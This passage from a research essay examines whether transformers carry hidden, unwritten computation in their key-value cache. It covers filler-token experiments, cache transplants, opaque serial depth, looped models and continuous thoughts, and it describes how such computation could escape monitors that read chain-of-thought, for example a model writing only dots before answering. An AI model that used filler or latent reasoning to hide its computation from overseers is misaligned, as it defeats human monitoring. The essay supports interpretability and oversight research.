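Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, put a time limit into entropy itself. Among all programs that run within $T$ steps, they pick the program $P^*$ that minimises its own length plus the average penalty for predicting the data with it:

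$$S_T(X) = |P^*| \qquad H_T(X) = \mathbb{E}\left[\log_2 \frac{1}{P^*(X)}\right]$$

The length $S_T$ is the epiplexity, which measures the structure that a time-limited observer can find in the data. The penalty $H_T$ is the time-bounded entropy, which measures what still looks random to that observer.

One of their experiments has the same form as the question about the cache. They started with random rows of 64 binary cells and updated each row 48 times by a fixed rule that sets each cell's next value from its current value and those of its two neighbours. They then trained language models to predict the last row from the first. The first row determines the last, so the conditional entropy of the last row given the first is zero for every rule. Under rule 15 the models soon predicted perfectly, under rule 54 they improved slowly, and under rule 30 they made no progress. Nearly everything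 in a stored copy of rule 30's last row would therefore be new to those models, even though they had the first row.

Of this framework's two measures, only time-bounded entropy applies to a cache. Epiplexity concerns the structure that a model absorbs from a whole dataset into its weights during training. The proofs also concern a coarser computational limit than the one on a later position. They separate problems solvable in polynomial time from harder ones, and rebuilding a cache takes only polynomial time. Finzi and colleagues suggest that finer limits, such as a fixed circuit depth, probably matter for machine learning too.

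Finzi and colleagues also criticise Xu and colleagues' measure because it limits the computation used to run a predictor but ignores the computation needed to find it. For example, a network with 20 hidden units can compute parity from the raw tosses. Unit $k$ switches on when there are at least $k$ 1s, and the output alternately adds and subtracts the units. If the family of predictors contains this network, the stored parity adds nothing by Xu and colleagues' measure, yet training may still fail to find such a network. Finzi and colleagues cite a 2018 proof by Raz that a learner with too little memory needs exponentially many random examples to learn a parity function when it isn't told which bits count.

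### Whether the probe did the computing

A probe that outputs the parity may have computed it itself instead of reading it from the cache. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) observe that an expressive enough probe can learn any task from a representation that loses nothing about its input. The full cache is such a representation, since it determines the tokens. The same problem applies at positions whose own token is a dot or other filler, because the vectors there also depend on all the earlier tokens.

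Hewitt and Liang's answer was to give the same probe a second task that the network has no reason to have solved. They probed ELMo, an earlier language model built from recurrent networks, for the part of speech of each word, with 45 possible tags. For the control task they drew a random tag for each word in the vocabulary and attached it to every occurrence of that word. A probe can only memorise these tags. The gap between the two accuracies is its selectivity:

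| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The large probe's near-perfect score on real tags is therefore weak evidence about ELMo. A linear probe reached 96.3% even on vectors from an untrained network.

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) takes high selectivity as a sign that the representation encodes the property, but two older papers give reasons for caution. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) argues that the control task is unlike language. The word "love" can be a noun or a verb, but in the control it always has the same tag, which rewards memorising. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), a probe built on a language model scored 74.48% on random tags, only 19.80 points below its score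 on real ones. That would make it the least selective probe in the comparison, but the paper's other tests pointed the opposite way. The paper attributes the conflict to the assumption that the vectors contain nothing about the random tags, when in fact they contain the word's identity, which determines the tag.

A random tag per word would be a poor control for parity. A better one would be the parity of an arbitrary half of the tosses, which the model had no reason to compute. A probe that recovers the tosses and computes parity itself should do about equally well on the control and the full parity. Conditional probing also helps, because the probe has the tosses in both runs and gets no credit for what it can extract from them. Choosing a linear probe isn't enough. In Gemma 3-4B, the cache entries of 16 later positions contain 1,114,112 numbers, more than the 1,048,576 possible strings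 of 20 tosses. A linear probe on all those entries might fit any labelling of the strings, so researchers should test it on strings it was not trained on.

Even if a linear probe reads the parity from the cache cleanly, the network may not have fully computed it. If the network had stored the 20 "at least $k$" signals and never combined them, the probe could compute the parity by adding and subtracting them. The network would have done only the nonlinear part of the work. *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt* (2026) uses a probe that is less able to do this. It takes the difference between the average vectors of two contrasting sets of examples and applies that direction to other data without further training, with shuffled labels and random directions as controls. The paper also lists a separate question from the probing literature, whether the model uses the information that a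 probe finds. A parity bit could be readable in the cache even if no later head ever fetched it. To test whether the model uses the bit, an experimenter has to change the stored entries and see whether the output changes.

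## How far computation can travel through the cache

In the parity example, layer 21 stored the result, and a later position could read it only at layer 21. Every entry in the cache works this way. Layer $\ell$ makes its keys and values from the residual stream that enters it, and only layer $\ell$ reads them at later positions. The information it reads goes into the residual stream that leaves layer $\ell$, so layer $\ell + 1$ is the lowest layer that can store anything based on that information. Information in the cache therefore moves only forward through the text and up through the layers.

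This creates a trade-off, which *information flow in transformers* explains. If a computation takes 80% of the layers, a later position can't read the result until it is 80% of the way through its own layers, which leaves only the last 20% to use it. A result from an early layer leaves more layers for further work, but fewer layers went into computing it.

### Three layers and four positions

Suppose a network has three layers, and its weights store an arbitrary table in which 7 leads to 2, 2 to 9, 9 to 4, 4 to 1, and so on. Each layer can do only one lookup, and no lookup can skip a step. The prompt is "7" followed by three dots.

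At position 1, the three layers turn 7 into 2, 2 into 9 and 9 into 4. At position 4, layer 1 can fetch the 7 and look up 2, layer 2 can get from 2 to 9, and layer 3 can get from 9 to 4. Reading from position 1 doesn't get the model any further, because layer 3 reads the 9 there. The 4 appears only in the residual stream that leaves layer 3, which no layer stores, so the dots don't bring the model any closer to the 1.

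Now suppose the model emits "4" after position 1 and reads it as input at position 2. Layer 1 at position 2 then starts from 4 and gets to 1 immediately.

To put this in general terms, let $D(p, \ell)$ be the longest chain of layers behind the residual stream at position $p$ after $\ell$ layers. If all tokens are known in advance, then

$$D(p, 0) = 0 \qquad D(p, \ell) = 1 + \max_{j \le p} D(j, \ell - 1)$$

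which gives $D(p, \ell) = \ell$ at every position. If the model emits every token after the first, each new position starts where the last one finished, so $D(p, 0) = D(p-1, L)$ for a network with $L$ layers, and $D(p, \ell) = (p-1)L + \ell$. Each cell below gives the longest chain with dots after the 7, then with emitted tokens after it.

| After layer | Position 1 | Position 2 | Position 3 | Position 4 |
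|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 / 3 | 3 / 6 | 3 / 9 | 3 / 12 |
| 2 | 2 / 2 | 2 / 5 | 2 / 8 | 2 / 11 |
| 1 | 1 / 1 | 1 / 4 | 1 / 7 | 1 / 10 |

Extra positions can still be useful because they add width, which lets the network do more work in parallel. If the prompt has four different starting numbers, each position can do one lookup in layer 1 and another in layer 2, and layer 3 at position 4 can add up the four results. The network then does eight lookups and a sum, with no chain longer than three layers.

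During prefill, the model can fill the cache for a known text of any length in one parallel pass through its $L$ layers, so no cache entry can depend on more than $L$ sequential layer computations.

### The way back down

Information can return from the top layer to the bottom only through an emitted token, which carries at most $\log_2 |V|$ bits. In Gemma 3-4B that is about 18 bits, while the final residual stream vector used to compute the token takes up 40,960. A thousand emitted tokens return at most 18,000 bits to the bottom layer, less than half the size of one such vector. The cache can carry far more information upward, since each layer stores 32,768 bits per token for later positions to read.

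The 18 bits in one token are more than enough for the lookup table, but an arbitrary ten-digit number needs 33 bits, so the model has to spread it over at least two tokens. While the model emits the first part, the rest can stay in the upper layers of the cache. Later positions can read it there and emit it, but they have few layers left to calculate with it until it has been fed back in as tokens.

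### Counting the routes

Janus, the writer whose post on information flow vgel and colleagues summarised, stresses how many routes there are through this grid. To get $m$ positions forward and $n$ layers up, information can take the steps in any order, which gives

$$\binom{m+n}{n}$$

routes. For example, to go two positions forward and one layer up, it can rise at the starting position, the next one or the last one, so there are three.

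The number of routes through the cache grows very fast with the length of the text, but the number of upward steps in each route, from one layer to the next, stays the same. In a network with 34 layers that all read the whole text, there are about $2 \times 10^{62}$ routes from the first layer to the last across 1,000 positions. Across 2,000 positions there are about $10^{72}$, more than six billion times as many. Each route has 33 upward steps in both cases.

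The number of routes doesn't measure capacity either, because they all run through the same roughly 34,000 residual vectors, one per layer and position, and the network adds their contents together wherever they meet. A single route would be enough for Janus's point that a model can draw on its earlier internal states.

### Blank tokens in theory

Merrill and Sabharwal (2025), in *Exact Expressive Power of Transformers with Padding*, prove a general result about which yes-or-no questions a transformer with a fixed number of layers can answer, for inputs of every length $n$, when blank tokens are appended to the input to widen the computation. The number of blanks may grow as any fixed power of $n$. Their transformers are slightly idealised, in that each head attends only to the best-matching positions and averages any ties.

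Merrill and Sabharwal show that a fixed-depth transformer with enough blanks can solve every problem in a class called $\mathsf{TC}^0$. Researchers already knew that blanks couldn't take such a transformer beyond this class. A problem is in $\mathsf{TC}^0$ if a circuit can solve it in a fixed number of stages, where each gate takes any number of inputs and checks whether all, any or most of them are true. As the input gets longer, the circuit may get wider at a polynomial rate but not deeper, and a simple rule must specify how to build the circuit for each length.

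Their proof gives each blank its own case to check. Suppose the task is to determine whether any three numbers in a list add up to 100. For a list of 20 numbers, there are $20^3 = 8{,}000$ ways to pick three places, counting different orders and repeats. Each blank fetches the numbers for one pick and adds them up, and attention then averages over the blanks to determine whether any sum equals 100. A longer list needs more blanks but no more layers.

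Other questions seem to need more depth, such as whether a road map has a route from town A to town B. If the network has already worked out which pairs of towns are within four roads of each other, it can find the pairs within eight by checking whether both towns are within four of some third town. Each round doubles the distance, so ten rounds are enough for 1,000 towns, and a blank for each triple of towns provides the width. But bigger maps need more rounds, and under standard conjectures no fixed number of layers can handle maps of every size, however many blanks one adds.

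Merrill and Sabharwal also let the network repeat a block of layers. With about $(\log n)^d$ repeats and enough blanks, it can solve exactly the problems in $\mathsf{TC}^d$, which are those solvable by circuits whose depth grows at that rate. Together, these classes make up $\mathsf{NC}$, the problems that many processors working in parallel can solve very quickly. Under standard conjectures, written chains of thought are more powerful still, because every emitted token starts another pass through the layers.

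A written chain of thought thus gives the network extra positions and a way to return results to the bottom layer. If its words had no bearing on the answer, it would provide only the positions. These theorems describe what happens as inputs grow, so they don't establish whether 34 layers are enough for a given puzzle. They also prove that suitable weights exist, but training may not find them. Merrill and Sabharwal note that attempts to make padding work in practice have had mixed results.

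### Opaque serial depth

In *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026) estimate the opaque serial depth of the Gemma 3 models, which is the length of the longest computation that passes through no interpretable intermediate step. They count steps by breaking the network into simple operations on at most two numbers. Adding eight numbers, for instance, takes three steps, because one can add them in pairs, add those sums in pairs, and then add the two results. In principle the depth is that of the shallowest circuit of reasonable size that computes the same function. Nobody can search all such circuits, so the paper reports upper bounds.

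If tokens count as interpretable, their bound for Gemma 3-4B on a text of $T$ tokens is

$$6036 + 10 \log_2 T$$

This is 6,036 for a single token and 6,206 for the maximum of 131,072 tokens, an increase of less than 3%. The increase comes from the five layers that attend to the whole text, where the sums get longer as the text does.

These numbers also show that a bounded depth can still be large, since thousands of elementary steps fit between one token and the next. Geoffrey Irving, quoted in the forum post *How concerned should we be about Astra’s recurrent architecture?*, asked experts on circuit complexity about this and reports their shared view that a depth bound helps only if it is very low. He writes that a depth in the hundreds makes it "a fake bound". The post takes him to mean hundreds of layers, since existing models already exceed a hundred elementary steps. The limit of $L$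 layers rules out arbitrarily long hidden chains, but some worrying computations may be short enough to fit within it.

The exact count depends on what one treats as a single step. Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026), in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, allow any function of two 32-bit numbers. For a standard transformer with $L$ layers, residual vectors of length $d$ and a text of $S$ tokens, they get a depth of roughly

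$$L \cdot \left(4\lceil \log_2 d \rceil + \lceil \log_2 S \rceil + 17\right)$$

With Gemma 3-4B's dimensions and a full-length text, the formula gives about 2,800, less than half of Brown-Cohen and colleagues' figure. It assumes that every layer attends to the whole text. Comparisons between models make more sense when their depths are counted in the same way, and Sheffield and colleagues suggest that developers with secret architectures report their models' depth as a multiple of a known model's.

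The depth also depends on which steps count as interpretable. Sheffield and colleagues count tokens as interpretable if the model first learned them by imitating human-understandable material, such as text or code, and nobody has since added new kinds of output or trained the model to use the tokens as a different type of data. The tokens still count even if reinforcement learning garbles the reasoning until nobody can follow it, so a developer can work out the depth before training starts. But a low depth doesn't guarantee that a reader will understand what passes through the tokens.

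Carrying a state from one token to the next doesn't necessarily add much depth. Sheffield and colleagues say it would be unreasonable to rate a model as deep just because it uses a cache. They rate Mamba, which passes a hidden state from token to token, only moderately higher, because an equivalent parallel computation exists and is only slightly deeper. But in the general recurrent networks that Brown-Cohen and colleagues consider, each state can be computed only after the one before it, so the depth grows with the number of tokens.

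### Looped transformers

A looped transformer runs some of its layers several times before it emits a token. If the three-layer network from earlier goes through all its layers twice, it can do six lookups at a single position. Repeating the whole pass $k$ times multiplies the depth by $k$.

As long as each pass through a looped model keeps its own keys and values, information still moves only upward through the layers, with the second pass counted as more layers on top of the first. *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?* points out that a 32-layer model looped twice is in principle no harder to monitor than an ordinary 64-layer model. The worry is that the number of loops is easy to raise. The research model Huginn was run with 64 loops at test time, though it isn't clear that such high counts would be worthwhile in larger models.

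The rule fails if different passes share cache space. Suppose each token gets eight passes, but the cache has room for entries from only four. Pass 5 then overwrites the entries from pass 1. In its own pass 1, the next token reads entries that already reflect four passes of work, so the cache carries results from later passes back to earlier ones. Each further token adds four passes to the chain of computation, which is 20 passes long by the fourth token instead of 8. According to Sheffield and colleagues, the paper that introduced Huginn proposes a shared cache of this sort, and its depth grows in proportion to the number of tokens.

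This distinction matters for GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026. Shortly before the release, The Information's *OpenAI Technique in ‘Astra’ Model Sparks Security Concerns* reported that a new technique would make the model reveal less of its thinking. Other accounts of the report identify the technique as looping. Kahn (2026), in *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI’s Astra model could make future ...*, states as fact that OpenAI looped part of the model. Sheffield and colleagues, writing after the release, still attribute this to "some reporting".

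OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, responded that the depth of Astra's computation graph is "within a factor of two of GPT-4". If so, any loops in Astra add little depth per token. Sheffield and colleagues think a two- or threefold increase in depth over OpenAI's previous models is plausible, since those may have been shallower than GPT-4. Ryan Greenblatt, one of Sheffield's co-authors, objected that Pachocki's statement would also be true of a model with a "dial" for depth that OpenAI has set low for now. Pachocki also didn't specify whether he meant the depth for one token or for a whole answer, which could be very different with a shared cache.

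Kahn also writes that a looped transformer's only natural-language output is its final answer. This is a mistake, because the model emits a token after its last pass, and that token can be part of a written chain of thought.

### Feeding back a vector

COCONUT, a method from Meta, feeds the top layer's residual vector directly into the first layer as the next input, without choosing a token. These vectors are called continuous thoughts. In the three-layer example, they would let position 4 reach the twelfth lookup without emitting any tokens in between. On a model with Gemma 3-4B's dimensions, they would also raise the capacity of the path from the top layer to the first from about 18 bits to 40,960 bits.

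If continuous thoughts count as uninterpretable, each one adds the depth of a full pass, so 1,000 steps make the computation 1,000 times as deep. It is debatable whether they should count that way. DiffusionGemma, a model from Google DeepMind, writes many tokens at once and refines them over several steps, passing both text and vectors from one step to the next. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (2026) estimates that its opaque serial depth is 28.6 times that of the corresponding Gemma 4 model if the vectors are uninterpretable, and 1.1 times if they are interpretable. Sheffield and colleagues note that the model's researchers could often work out what the vectors encode, but doubt that such methods can fully replace readable reasoning, especially in larger models.

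This extra depth adds no information to the cache, as long as the software computes what it feeds back by a fixed rule. In a looped model, the repeated layers are just more layers. The induction from tokens to cache still works even if passes share cache space, because each overwrite also follows a fixed rule. With continuous thoughts, the prompt determines the first vector, the prompt and the first vector determine the second, and so on. The prompt therefore determines the whole cache, and $H(C \mid x)$ is still zero, even after 1,000 steps without emitting text.

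Rebuilding the cache takes much longer when a model reasons in continuous thoughts rather than tokens. If an ordinary transformer has emitted 1,000 reasoning tokens, an auditor who has them can recompute all the keys and values in one parallel pass, because the tokens record everything that went from the top layer back to the bottom. If the model had 1,000 continuous thoughts and nobody saved them, the auditor has to run 1,000 passes one after another. If the software also adds random noise to each thought vector, rerunning those passes won't recover the original cache, which then contains information that no token records.

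## Experiments that find unstated computation at cached positions

To test whether training finds weights that make good use of blank tokens, researchers usually place filler tokens, such as a row of dots or the numbers from 1 to 50, between a question and its answer. The filler has no relevant content and is the same for every question, so if a model answers better with it than without it, the model probably computed and cached something useful at those positions.

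### Early failures and a small success

The first experiments found no sign of unstated computation. In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023), Lanham, Chen and colleagues replaced a commercial model's written reasoning with periods, and the model did no better than when it answered immediately. *LLMs are (mostly) not helped by filler tokens*, a post from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, describes similar tests on GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and Claude 2. Writing filler such as "a b c d e" before solving a maths problem didn't help these models either.

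These results could mean that transformers can't learn to use filler, or only that the benchmarks didn't suit it. Pfau, Merrill and Bowman (2024), in *Let's Think Dot by Dot*, therefore built a task that should suit filler. The model gets a list of digit strings and has to decide whether any three add up to zero in every place, ignoring carries. For 01, 10, 73 and 27 the answer is yes, because the first digits of 10, 73 and 27 add up to 10, and so do the second digits.

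A row of dots can split up this work, with one dot for each pair of strings. At one dot, a layer retrieves 73 and 27 and adds them to get 90. The next layer searches for a string that would turn 90 into 00, and finds 10. The answer position then only has to check whether any dot has a match.

Pfau and colleagues trained four-layer transformers with 34 million parameters from random weights. The models reached 100% accuracy with dots but failed without them, even after five times as many training steps. The gap widened as the lists grew to 12 strings.

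In Pfau and colleagues' second task, the model counts pairs that add up to zero, but the strings are encoded and the key comes last. The model can't decode the strings until it reaches the key, so the useful computation has to happen after that. With filler tokens after the key, accuracy reached 94%. Pfau and colleagues compare this setup to a long document with a question at the end.

The models learned to use the dots only because their training data also included worked solutions that listed the sum of every pair and split into parallel parts. When each step in the worked solutions instead depended on the result of the previous one, as in most human reasoning, the models didn't learn to use the dots. Pfau and colleagues concluded that the language models of 2024 were unlikely to benefit from filler, but warned against extrapolating to larger models.

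### Gains without special training

Ryan Greenblatt's tests of newer commercial models, reported in two posts from 2025 and 2026, justified the warning. *Reading Between the Dots* (Brauer, Verdun and Marks, 2026) summarises the results. Several Gemini and Claude models did better with filler on questions that chain facts together, though nobody had trained them for it. With 300 counting tokens, Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy on three-step questions rose from 18% to 34%.

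Redwood Research's *Measuring no CoT math time horizon* reports that Greenblatt also found that repeating the problem substantially improves performance. Causal masking may be part of the reason, since early positions in the first copy can't attend to later words, while every position in the repeat can attend to the whole problem.

Outsiders can't inspect the internal states of Gemini or Claude, so Brauer and colleagues tested two large models with public weights, DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2. They instructed each model to answer without explanation and gave it five worked examples that also contained filler. The table shows accuracy without and with filler.

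| Task | Example | DeepSeek V3 | Kimi K2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-fact addition | The age at which Mozart died, plus 93 | 54% → 72% | not reported |
| Two-fact addition | The atomic number of tungsten plus that of carbon | 21.1% → 24.1% | 27.3% → 35.6% |
| Letter position | The last letter of the capital of Haryana | 61% → 70% | 69% → 75% |
| System of equations | bec = 50, cad = 2bec − 21, what is 2cad − 29? | 31.1% → 61.0% | 18.4% → 36.4% |

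For one-fact addition, Brauer and colleagues removed any fact that the model couldn't reliably state when asked directly, so its errors there rarely come from not knowing the fact. The equations need no outside knowledge, but they contain irrelevant variables that the model has to ignore. Kimi K2 got easier equations, with smaller constants and every coefficient set to 2, so its scores on them are not comparable with DeepSeek's.

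The gains are uneven. On two-fact addition, a counting sequence changed about 9% of DeepSeek's answers from wrong to right, but it also changed enough from right to wrong that the net improvement was small. Qwen 3 480B, another large open model, went from 43% to 47% on letter positions and gained nothing on addition. Scores rose with filler length up to a point, then leveled off, and fell at extreme lengths.

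Filler made of dots, numbers in order or letters in order worked about equally well on one-fact addition. Scrambled numbers and letters still helped, but accuracy levelled off about 10 points lower. So the content of the filler has some effect, perhaps because a scrambled sequence disrupts the model.

Filler placed before the question gave no benefit on these tasks. It lengthens the prompt as much as filler placed after the question, but causal masking prevents its cache entries from depending on the question. This control suggests that filler after the question does not help merely by lengthening the prompt.

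Brauer and colleagues also tested Kimi K2.5, which its developer had trained to reason in writing. With written reasoning suppressed, filler raised its accuracy from 39% to 48% on two-fact addition and from 31% to 46% on equations. When the model had to write the filler itself, it did so in 71% of attempts. In those attempts, its accuracy on equations rose from 28.7% to 39.2% with 25 dots and to 45.8% with 25 counting tokens. A monitor reading that output would have seen a row of dots or a count to 25, followed by a number.

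### From the question to the dots to the answer

On one-fact addition, the position where DeepSeek produces its answer directs about 70–90% of its attention to the instructions and worked examples, with or without filler. Without filler, its attention to the question peaks at 15.8%, at layer 40. With filler, the question gets 3–4% at that layer, while the filler gets 13% if there are ten dots and 18% if there are a hundred. The dots in turn attend to the question and to earlier dots. Brauer and colleagues describe this as a relay from question to filler to answer.

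Attention weights show which positions a given position attends to, but not what information it gets from them. To see that, Brauer and colleagues used the logit lens, which multiplies the residual stream at some layer and position by the matrix that normally turns the last layer's output into vocabulary scores. If "74" gets the highest score of all the number tokens at a dot, the residual stream there probably encodes 74, the atomic number of tungsten.

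On two-fact addition, the first number showed up mainly in the first few dots and the second number in later dots. The sum appeared in the last layers, just before the answer position. When DeepSeek answered wrongly, both numbers were still present but the sum was missing, so it had retrieved the facts but failed to add them.

Unlike a trained probe, the lens can't have learned to do the addition itself, because it uses the model's own final matrix. However, it is unreliable in early layers and misses anything that matrix doesn't pick up.

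Brauer and colleagues compared three conditions on the equations, with 500 examples each. In the example from the table, the chain of results is 50, 100, 79, 158, 129. Without filler, these results all appear at the answer position, with the early ones in lower layers and the answer near the top. With 25 filler dots, they appear in the same order of depth but are spread across the dots. With written reasoning, each result appears just before the position where the model writes it down.

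This fits the depth limit, under which filler adds positions but doesn't lengthen the chain of computation. The dots seem to give DeepSeek more room for a calculation it could already attempt in one pass. It is less clear why this should double its score on a chain of dependent steps. The model might compute the same result at several dots, making an error at any one of them less harmful, or it might compute different parts of the problem at different dots. Brauer and colleagues haven't identified the attention heads involved, and they describe the comparison as a visual one on a single task.

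### Transplanting the dots

Even if a number can be read from the dots, the model might not use it to produce the answer. Brauer and colleagues tested whether it does with cache transplants, replacing some of one run's cached keys and values with those from another run while leaving the tokens unchanged.

Suppose the target question asks for the age at which Mozart died plus 62. The right answer is 35 + 62 = 97. The donor question asks for the atomic number of silicon plus 62, which is 14 + 62 = 76. A hundred dots follow each question. The experiment then goes as follows:

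1. The model processes the two prompts separately, which produces two caches.
2. The software replaces the target's keys and values at the dots with the donor's, at every layer. The entries for the Mozart question and everything before it stay as they were.
3. The model generates the next token of the target run. The answer position can now read the question about Mozart directly, but the dots it reads come from the question about silicon.
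4. The researchers check how highly the donor's answer, 76, ranks among all the tokens in the vocabulary, and compare this with its rank before the transplant.

Both questions add the same number, so a model that takes its fact from the dots should answer 76. On 500 such pairs with DeepSeek V3, the donor's answer moved from rank 96 to rank 11 and became the model's answer in 13% of cases. This share rose to 22% among pairs where the model had answered the donor question correctly and the target question wrongly. The effect also grew with the number of dots.

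Some of the rise in rank may occur because the transplant makes the model less sure of 97, which would move up many other plausible numbers, including 76. That could hardly explain why the model gives the donor's exact answer in one case out of eight. But the experiment can't show whether the dots store the fact, 14, or the finished sum, 76, because either would produce the same answer.

The equations provide stronger evidence because the model had to calculate the stored value. Brauer and colleagues used 409 pairs of problems with the same final arithmetic but different values for the variable in question, such as cad in the earlier example. The transplant raised the donor's answer from rank 236 to rank 15. It changed the model's answer in 34.7% of cases, but the new answer was the donor's in only 6.4%. When the answer changed, the mixed signals usually produced a third answer. The model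 can still read the original equations directly, and apparently it doesn't rely on the dots alone.

Two-fact addition allowed a finer test because the two numbers show up at different filler dots, so it should be possible to change one number by transplanting only its own dots. Brauer and colleagues chose pairs of questions that shared one element and differed in the other. They labelled a dot as holding a number if the lens detected that number there in more than 15% of examples, then transplanted all the dots, only the labelled ones, or only the rest.

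| Number that differs | Positions transplanted | How many | Places the donor's answer rose | Donor's answer given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | All filler | 53 | 70 | 7.4% |
| First | Labelled | 12 | 65 | 4.4% |
| First | Rest | 41 | 12 | 0.0% |
| Second | All filler | 53 | 58 | 2.8% |
| Second | Labelled | 16 | 49 | 1.1% |
| Second | Rest | 37 | 12 | 0.2% |

The minority of positions where the lens found a number therefore had most of the effect on the answer. This is good evidence that the lens picks up something the model uses. The pattern was weaker with stricter thresholds of 20% and 30%, which Brauer and colleagues take as a sign that each number is spread over several dots.

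These results also show why the two camps in the dispute about the cache can both cite the same fact. Let $F$ be the dots, $C_F$ the cache entries at their positions, and $x$ all the processed tokens, including the question. In any ordinary run,

$$H(C_F \mid F) > 0 \qquad H(C_F \mid x) = 0$$

The dots are the same whether the question is about Mozart or silicon, but it takes both the dots and the question to determine the dots' cache entries.

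### Decoding without knowing what to look for

An auditor doesn't usually know which hidden number to search for, so Brauer and colleagues built a decoding method that uses only the internal states. It applies the logit lens at every filler position in each layer of the upper half of the network, then subtracts each token's average score over all examples to remove tokens that score highly whatever the question. It sums the remaining scores across layers and positions and passes the 50 top-scoring tokens to another language model, the judge. The judge has to guess what the first model was working on without seeing the question or the answer.

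Claude Sonnet 4.6, acting as the judge, included the right value among its top guesses in 82–94% of the examples that the model tested had answered correctly, depending on the task and model. For most tasks the judge had two guesses at one value, but for two-fact addition it had to name both numbers. To see how well the judge could do by guessing, Brauer and colleagues gave it the token list from a different example, and its accuracy fell to around 1%.

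The rates without a judge were lower, and the difference is somewhat suspicious. On two-fact addition with DeepSeek V3, both numbers were the top two number tokens in 35.2% of examples, while the judge named both in 82.3%. One token list began with the Chinese word for boron and then "Neptune", with "93", "5" and "Np" further down. Anyone who knows the periodic table can infer 5 from boron and 93 from Np, the symbol for neptunium. The question had presumably named those elements, so a dot could contain "boron" even if the model had not looked up its atomic number there.

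Brauer and colleagues tested what the judge contributes. When they left only the numbers in the list, accuracy on DeepSeek fell to 36.4%, about the same as without a judge. When they kept the words but replaced the two correct numbers with random ones, the judge still named both correct numbers in 39.2% of examples. They conclude that the judge selects candidates from the list instead of generating them. But in those 39.2% of examples, the judge must have worked out the missing numbers from the remaining tokens, which suggests that it does sometimes generate candidates. Powerful probes raise the same problem, because they can compute an answer themselves instead of reading it from the model's activations.

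A judge can't guess the equations' values from context, because the variables have nonsense names and random values. The value of the queried variable was among the top two number tokens in 82.1% of DeepSeek's examples without a judge, and in 82.6% with one. The prompt doesn't state that value, and the method found it at positions where the text contains only filler. This is the clearest sign among the decoding results that the filler dots hold computed results as well as copies of the question.

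Brauer and colleagues limit their claims to tasks like these, where each hidden step is a number or a name. A goal or an intention to deceive may not correspond to any single token, and a model might learn to spread its computation across the dots in ways the lens can't detect. They did most of the internal analysis on models with weights rounded to 4 bits, but the two-fact results were much the same when checked at DeepSeek's original precision.

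### Planning ahead in ordinary text

Ordinary text rarely contains long rows of dots, but it does contain many words that need little computation, and a model could use those positions to prepare for what comes later.

In *Do language models plan ahead for future tokens?*, Wu and colleagues (2024) distinguish two ways the state at one token can be useful for later ones. In pre-caching, the model computes something at the current position that doesn't help with the next token but will help with a later one. With breadcrumbs, the model computes only what the next token requires, and the same results happen to be useful at later positions. For example, after "The capital of France is", a model needs to represent Paris to predict the next word, and that representation may help again if a sentence about the Louvre follows.

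A model may store useful content in the cache because later tokens will need it, which is called pre-caching, or the features it computes to predict the next token may also happen to help later. Finding useful content there doesn't settle which explanation is right. Wu and colleagues tested for pre-caching by changing how the model is trained. In ordinary training, a prediction error at a late position changes the weights partly through the keys and values from earlier positions, which trains the network to store things that later tokens will need. Myopic training blocks this route, so each position learns only to predict its own next token. If pre-caching matters, a myopically trained model should do noticeably worse than an ordinary one.

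Wu and colleagues first studied pre-caching on an artificial task that a transformer can't solve without it. With natural language, they found little pre-caching in GPT-2, a small model from 2019. Pre-caching became more important as models got larger, and they no longer considered it negligible in the larger ones. Breadcrumbs may therefore explain most of what small models carry forward, but the GPT-2 result is weak evidence about current models.

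A later study, *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors* (2026), supports the breadcrumbs explanation in a larger model, Gemma 2. The researchers used a linear map to predict tokens up to five places beyond the next one from the residual stream at a single position, then checked which of the model's features the map relied on. At every distance, the map's reliance on a feature correlated negatively with how much the model had learned that feature for the sake of later tokens, so the map relied more on features that served the immediate prediction. If pre-caching were behind the ability to look ahead, the map should have relied most on the features learned for later tokens.

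The researchers call this strong evidence for breadcrumbs. It is fairly strong for the short distances and simple predictions they tested, but a linear map that has to work for all kinds of text could easily miss a plan that the model makes only in unusual situations, or one that spans a whole sentence.

How far ahead a model looks seems to depend on the task. *Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025) took everything a model had computed on a prompt that could affect later tokens, compressed it into a short code, and measured how much the code had in common with the tokens the model went on to generate. For strings from an artificial grammar, where local rules largely fix the next symbol, the overlap was mostly with the next few tokens. When the task was to find a path through a network of points, the overlap stayed comparatively high for tokens further ahead.

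That makes sense, because a wrong first step can ruin the whole path. But the measurement doesn't prove that the model worked out the path before taking the first step. The prompt determines which paths are possible, so a code that recorded only the start and the destination would also share information with the tokens that follow.

When a model writes rhyming verse, researchers can identify the word it plans to rhyme with and change it. Anthropic's *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025) describes how Claude 3.5 Haiku completed a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it". At the line break, before the model had written any of the second line, the researchers found active features for possible rhymes, including "rabbit" and "habit". Without intervention, the model wrote a line that ended in "rabbit". When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" feature at the line break, it wrote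 a different line that ended in "habit". When they inserted a feature for "green", it wrote a line that led up to "green", although "green" doesn't rhyme with "grab it".

In this example, the line break works much like a dot. Its text contains nothing about rabbits, and until the model writes the planned rhyme, information about it can reach later positions only through the cache. The researchers changed the plan and saw the line change with it, which is more convincing than a correlation between an internal state and a later word. But verse practically requires choosing the rhyme in advance, so the example shows that a model can plan this way and gives little idea of how often it does so in ordinary prose.

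### How much models can do without writing it down

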